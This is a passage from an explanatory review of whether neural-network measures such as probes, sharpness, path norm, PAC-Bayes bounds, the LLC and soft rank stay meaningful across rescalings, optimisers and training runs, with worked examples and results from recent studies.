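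This is a serious problem for any measure based on the overall size or spread of activations. Suppose a network refuses a request when it detects both a dangerous topic and a subtle sign of bad intent. The topic is simpler and might account for most of the variation in the activations, although the network needs both features to refuse. Somebody comparing two networks by their activations could also conclude that they work differently when they only learned the same features in a different order.

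### Testing a measure against use

Researchers now often combine probes with interventions. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) copied activations from a model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before an answer) into another run, a technique called patching, and trained probes to predict from the activations whether each patch succeeded. Patches from early in the chain succeeded more often, so a probe could have scored well from position alone. To rule this out, the researchers trained control probes on labels shuffled among activations from the same position. All 50 real probes in the main experiments beat their controls, by an average of 0.28 for a Llama model and 0.26 for a Qwen model, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

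Such probes come closer to measuring use, because their labels come from what the model did. But they have to be trained on the results of many interventions, so they save much less work than a measure on activations was supposed to. A measure would be more useful if researchers could first check it against interventions and then use it without them.

A good first check would be to test the measure on networks where we already know what information the task requires. The measure should give tense a lower score in a network trained only on past-tense sentences than in one whose task required tense, which probe accuracy failed to do. It should give about equal scores to the simple and complicated features in the networks that Lampinen and colleagues built. In the Othello model, it should give the board state a high score whether the squares are labeled black and white or "mine" and "yours".

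The measure would then have to work in an ordinary language model, on many more than six properties. For each property, researchers would change its value by a precise method, confirm with a new probe that the change lasted through the later layers, and compare its effect on the output with the effect of an equally large random change. If code length, for example, ranked 50 properties in nearly the same order as those effects, including some not used to develop the method, it would be reasonable to treat code length as a sign that the model uses a property. Elazar and colleagues compared damage only with probe accuracy, so their results don't show whether code length would do better.

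## Do measures on weights compare across training runs and rescalings?

Many different sets of weights produce the same outputs, so a measure on weights can change a lot while the behaviour stays the same. For example, a tiny network might multiply its input by w₁, turn a negative result into 0 (the ReLU function), and then multiply by w₂. Multiplying w₁ by 10 and dividing w₂ by 10 doesn't change any of its outputs. The same rescaling works on whole layers of any ReLU network, with any positive factor α, because multiplying ReLU's input by α multiplies its output by α.

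Suppose the correct output equals the input, and the inputs are positive with an average square of 1. The loss is then (w₁w₂ − 1)². Its sharpness, the largest curvature in any direction, is 2(w₁² + w₂²) at any minimum.

| Measure | w₁ = 1, w₂ = 1 | w₁ = 10, w₂ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of squared weights | 2 | 100.01 |
| Sharpness | 4 | 200.02 |
| Sharpness relative to the size of each weight | 4 | 4 |
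| Path norm | 1 | 1 |
| True LLC | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Estimated LLC | 0.14 | 0.48 |

In 2017, Laurent Dinh and colleagues used rescalings like this one to show that a network can generalise well however sharp its minimum is. Some measures don't change under these rescalings. Relative sharpness is measured by changing each weight in proportion to its size, so a weight of 10 moves a hundred times as far as a weight of 0.1. The path norm multiplies the squared weights along each route from input to output, adds up the products and takes the square root, so the factors of 10 and 1/10 cancel.

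The LLC escapes too, because rescaling multiplies the volume of nearly-as-good weights by a constant but doesn't affect how fast that volume shrinks. Its estimator doesn't, because the random walk's pull back to the starting weights depends on ordinary distance. The last row of the table shows what an ideal walk would give with the pull and temperature that Urdshals and colleagues used for the Pythia models. (The temperature sets how strongly the loss affects the walk.)

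Urdshals and colleagues couldn't get stable estimates at the theoretically recommended temperature, and other temperatures give different estimates. Their estimates were in the hundreds for models with millions to billions of weights, and they consider these values unrealistic. They therefore compare only checkpoints of the same model, with the same settings, and hope the error affects them all in the same way.

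### Comparisons over many networks

Researchers have tested measures by training many networks and checking whether each measure ranked them by how well they generalised. By 2020, Yiding Jiang and colleagues had published a large comparison of this kind, and so had Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and colleagues. Jiang's group tested more than 40 measures on over 10,000 networks and scored each measure by Kendall's τ, the share of pairs of networks it ranks correctly minus the share it ranks wrongly.

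Earlier work proposed combining sharpness with the size of the weights. *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that two measures of this kind scored only 0.360 and 0.398 in Jiang's comparison, which means they ranked about 70% of pairs correctly, when guessing would get 50%. Leaving out the size of the weights made little difference. Neither of the large comparisons found a measure that explained generalisation under every change to training.

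### Small changes in training

Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, found that ordinary training can produce the same kind of discrepancy. This matters more than the rescaling result, because rescaling a network by hand is artificial. They trained ResNet-50, a deep image classifier, on between 100 and 50,000 pictures of clothing, changing only the optimiser or the learning rate. These changes barely affected the test error.

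The path norm depended heavily on the optimiser and learning rate. With stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and momentum, it started near 100,000 and fell steadily as the training set grew. With the Adam optimiser at the same learning rate, it was around 0.1 and had no steady trend. With Adam at a tenth of that learning rate, it started at 100,000 or more and fell by a factor of about 10,000.

Changing the learning rate can even reverse a trend. Zhang and Louis gave wrong labels to a growing share of the training images, which makes a network generalise worse. As that share grew, the path norm fell when they trained with SGD at a learning rate of 0.001, but rose at 0.1.

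So it isn't enough for a measure to stay the same under the rescaling in the table, as the path norm does. One reason is that many networks contain normalisation layers, which cancel out a tenfold increase in the weights just before them. The output stays the same, but the path norm can become much larger because nothing else in the weights offsets the increase.

Zhang and Louis proved that, in a network whose output doesn't depend on the overall scale of its weights, two training schedules give the same function at every step. One keeps the learning rate and weight decay fixed, and the other increases the learning rate exponentially and adjusts the weight decay to match. If the second schedule makes the weights grow by an extra 0.1% per step, after 10,000 steps they are about 22,000 times as large as under the first. When Zhang and Louis tried schedules of this kind on handwritten digits,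 the path norm and several PAC-Bayes measures rose by many orders of magnitude while the test error barely changed.

They also compared ordinary runs whose test errors were within one percentage point of each other. The runs covered two image datasets, three network designs, two optimisers and seven learning rates. The table shows the typical factor by which a measure differed between two such runs.

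| Measure | Typical factor |
|---|---|
| Number of weights | 1 |
| PAC-Bayes, with noise scaled to the weights | 1.1 |
| PAC-Bayes, with unscaled noise | 1.7 |
| Path norm | 2.9 |
| Distance of the weights from their starting values | 4.1 |
| Product of the most each layer can stretch its input | 3 × 10²⁸ |

The last figure is so large partly because deep networks multiply dozens of layers together. The first figure shows that stability alone doesn't make a measure useful, since the number of weights is perfectly stable but doesn't reflect what a network of a given size has learned. The version of PAC-Bayes with scaled noise does surprisingly well, which suggests that accounting for the size of the weights removes much of the problem.

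Zhang and Louis argue that a measure should change if and only if the network's predictions change. This is their reply to the possible objection that a good measure should depend on the optimiser, since different optimisers find different solutions. Their standard is fair for the matched schedules, where the functions are identical. It is less convincing for the runs in the table, because two networks with the same test error may still make different predictions on unfamiliar inputs. Some of the variation could reflect differences in behaviour that the test error misses, though these seem unlikely to explain a factor of 10²⁸.

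### A measure that ignores the data's difficulty

A measure can also fail by staying the same when it should change. People often regard the PAC-Bayes measure with unscaled noise as one of the most reliable. Zhang and Louis computed it for ResNet-50 networks, each trained on one of three kinds of image: handwritten digits, clothing or colour photographs. The networks' test errors differed clearly and fell at different rates as the training sets grew, but the measure was nearly the same for all three.

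A bound based on functions instead of trained weights did much better. It uses the probability that a network with random weights gets every training label right, as in the earlier PAC-Bayes formula. It ranked the three datasets correctly and roughly matched how fast the error fell on each.

The bound also passed a test with shuffled pixels. A fully connected network has no built-in information about which pixels are neighbours, so rearranging every image in the same way gives it an equivalent task. The network's test error stayed at about 3%, and the bound stayed at 14.2%. When every image had its own random arrangement, the error rose to about 50% and the bound to 53.2%. The path norm in this case ranged from 0.1 to 6.6, depending on the optimiser and when training stopped.

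However, the bound is stable because it leaves out the trained weights. Zhang and Louis calculate it from an approximation to an infinitely wide network, so two networks with the same design and training data get the same value even if one generalises much better. The bound is useful for judging how hard a dataset is for a given design, but not for choosing between two trained models.

In 2022, Sanae Lotfi and colleagues compressed trained networks to obtain very tight bounds on the networks' errors on new data. Zhang and Louis found that the complexity term in these bounds, essentially the length in bits of a code for the weights, hardly changed as the training set grew. The bounds were tight mainly because they also included the compressed network's errors on its training data, which rose towards its errors on new data.

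### Counting the directions that matter

Some results are much more favourable. Shoham, Mor-Yosef and Avron (2025), in *Flatness After All?*, argue that sharpness is a good idea measured badly. Instead of adding up the curvatures or taking the largest, they count how many directions are noticeably curved. If the curvatures are h₁, h₂ and so on, and d is the strength of weight decay, their "soft rank" is

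Σ hᵢ / (hᵢ + d)

A direction adds nearly 1 to the soft rank if its curvature is far above d, and nearly 0 if it is far below. If the curvatures are 100, 1 and 0.01 and d is 0.1, the soft rank is 1.00 + 0.91 + 0.09 = 2.0. Raising the largest curvature to 1,000 makes the total curvature about ten times as large but leaves the soft rank at 2.0. In practice, the curvatures are replaced with those of the Fisher information matrix, which can be calculated from the network's own predictions.

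They also have an answer to the rescaling argument. Weight decay penalises the sum of squared weights, so it would pull the weights 10 and 0.1 back towards 1 and 1, and the rescaled network is no longer a minimum. Rescaling also barely changes the soft rank when d is small. With a d of 0.01, the tiny network's soft rank is 0.998 before rescaling and 1.000 after. Near a bowl-shaped minimum, an ideal LLC estimate is half of a soft rank whose d is set by the walk's pull and temperature. In the table of rescalings, d was 10, which is why the two estimates were so far apart.

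The theory predicts that a well-calibrated network, one whose confidence matches its accuracy, has a generalisation gap of about the soft rank divided by the number of training examples. Shoham and colleagues tested small image classifiers on three datasets, with various training settings and 5,000 to 20,000 training images. The soft rank, calculated from the training data alone, had a τ of 0.84 with the generalisation gap, so it ranked 92% of pairs correctly. The total curvature had a τ of 0.28 and the largest curvature 0.08. An approximation to the soft rank that takes less compute reached 0.78.

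The result is impressive, but the networks differed in weight decay, which is part of the soft rank formula. Stronger weight decay automatically lowers the soft rank and often also reduces the gap, so it would help to know how well the measure ranks networks with equal weight decay.

The correlation also weakened when networks overfitted, so the soft rank is least reliable for the networks people most want to detect. In the full formula, the soft rank is multiplied by the ratio of a network's error to its uncertainty, and that ratio can't be estimated from training data if the network has memorised the answers. If it gives every correct training answer a probability of at least 0.99, the ratio is at most 0.02 on the training data but can be very large on new data.

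### Sharpness and complexity together

Cheng and colleagues returned to the old proposal of combining sharpness with complexity, but didn't merge the two into one number. They looked only at pairs of networks in which one was both less sharp and less complex than the other, and counted how often that network had the larger generalisation gap. Guessing would give 50%. (This leaves out every pair on which sharpness and complexity disagree, so a low rate doesn't mean that the measures can rank all the networks.)

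The experiments covered four measures of sharpness and four of complexity, on several designs of image classifier. The table shows the percentage of wrong predictions for three of the sixteen pairs of one sharpness measure and one complexity measure. "Local" sharpness is the curvature of the loss at the trained weights, and "wide" sharpness is how much the loss rises when each weight changes at random by about half its size. Both are relative to the size of the weights. The weight norm measures the size of the weights, and the function norm measures the size of the network's output scores on a fixed set of images.

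| Networks compared | Local sharpness, weight norm | Wide sharpness, weight norm | Wide sharpness, function norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 3.5% | 3.0% | 1.5% |
| ResNet18 without normalisation | 49.5% | 3.4% | 1.5% |
| WideResNet without normalisation | 51.0% | 40.0% | 31.3% |
| Several designs | 65.6% | 29.9% | 2.1% |
| Several designs and optimisers | 64.6% | 27.0% | 6.6% |
| Several designs and datasets | 41.0% | 30.7% | 2.7% |

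Almost any measure works for ordinary ResNet18 networks. Cheng and colleagues suggest that training with weight decay keeps the layers' weights in balance, so the weight norm is meaningful even though rescaling could change it. When networks of different designs are mixed, the function norm still works but the weight norm does not. A measure that works well within one design may therefore be useless for comparing two designs, and testing it on only one would not reveal the problem.

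The function norm's success is weaker evidence for measures on weights than it looks. The norm depends only on the network's outputs, so rescaling the weights in ways that preserve those outputs cannot affect it. It is also closely related to what it predicts, because the generalisation gap here is test loss minus training loss. Suppose a network gets 5% of test images wrong, each time scoring the wrong answer 10 higher than the right one. These mistakes add about 0.5 to its test loss. Doubling all its scores doubles the function norm and raises the 0.5 to about 1, but doesn't change how the network classifies any image. The function norm may therefore partly measure overconfidence, and testing it against accuracy would help to show how much.

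The improvement from local to wide sharpness is harder to dismiss, since it appeared with several measures of complexity. It might also matter for the LLC, whose theoretical definition uses the limit of tiny increases in loss. But none of the sixteen combinations worked for the WideResNets without normalisation, and Cheng and colleagues don't know whether they need better measures or a third factor.

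### Matching networks by what they will do next

Networks can also be compared by whether they respond alike to further training. Truong (2026), in *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*, tested this on small transformers learning to add numbers modulo 97. Truong tripled the weight decay for 200 steps on checkpoints from many runs, then compared each one's test loss at step 500 with that of an identical copy whose weight decay hadn't changed.

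The response was a stable property of a checkpoint. Truong repeated the experiment three times for each checkpoint, with different random batches of training data. Differences between checkpoints accounted for 93% of the variation in the response, and differences between repeats accounted for the rest. The checkpoints' share fell to 59% after 1,000 steps and 53% after 2,000, as the effects of the random batches built up.

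Truong then computed fifteen descriptors of each checkpoint, five each for its weights, its activations and the state of its optimiser. Weight norm, training loss and test loss accounted for most of the information in these descriptors. Within a run, the remainder still helped to predict which checkpoints had unusual responses for that run, with a correlation of 0.33 to 0.46 on runs left out of the fitting. This finding is provisional, because Truong had used some of the same data to design the analysis.

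The harder task was to find, for each checkpoint, a partner from a separately trained run that would respond in the same way. Adding the descriptors to the three basic measurements made the partners' responses 16.1% closer. To test whether this improvement came from new information in the descriptors, Truong made 100 placebos. Each placebo kept the part of the descriptors that the basic measurements could predict and swapped the rest between runs, which assigned it to the wrong checkpoints. Thirty placebos did at least as well as the real descriptors, and the median improvement across all placebos was 12.9%. Most of the apparent benefit therefore came from giving the matching procedure extra versions of the basic measurements it already had.

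Descriptors can work within a run and fail between runs, like two thermometers with different zero points. Each thermometer correctly shows when its own room gets warmer, but equal readings don't mean that the rooms are equally warm. With fifteen descriptors, differences in the irrelevant ones can also hide a close match in the few that matter.

Truong also checked that the test could detect a real effect by adding an artificial signal to the descriptors. The test detected this signal reliably once it was about 7.7 times as strong as the corresponding signal in the real descriptors. Truong's conclusion that the failure is unlikely to be due to an insensitive test holds for a strong signal shared between runs, but the test would probably have missed a shared signal as weak as the one actually measured. The experiment also covers only one task, one small design and one change to training.

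### When two models' numbers can be compared

The safest comparison is between checkpoints from one run, using the same estimator with the same settings. For separately trained networks of the same design, a difference is worth interpreting only if it is much larger than the differences among runs that behave alike. For example, path norms of 10 and 20 are no reason to expect different test errors, because runs with nearly equal errors typically differ by more than that. Between designs, even exact values may not be comparable. Cullen and colleagues showed that, among networks that have all learned modular addition, wider ones have higher LLCs.

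Zhang and Louis want an audit to be as routine as error bars. Anyone who proposes a measure would report how it changes with the optimiser and learning rate, whether it ranks datasets by difficulty, and whether it keeps drifting after the network has fitted its training data. For comparisons between models, the audit should also include designs that weren't used to choose the measure. The measure should beat loss, weight norm and a placebo like Truong's on those designs.

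Zhang and Louis didn't score the LLC for stability, but a first test would take little compute and no new training. Somebody could take one trained ReLU network, rescale its layers by several factors, and estimate the LLC each time with the same settings. The true LLC is the same for every version, so any difference beyond the random variation between repeated estimates would come from the estimator's sensitivity to scale.
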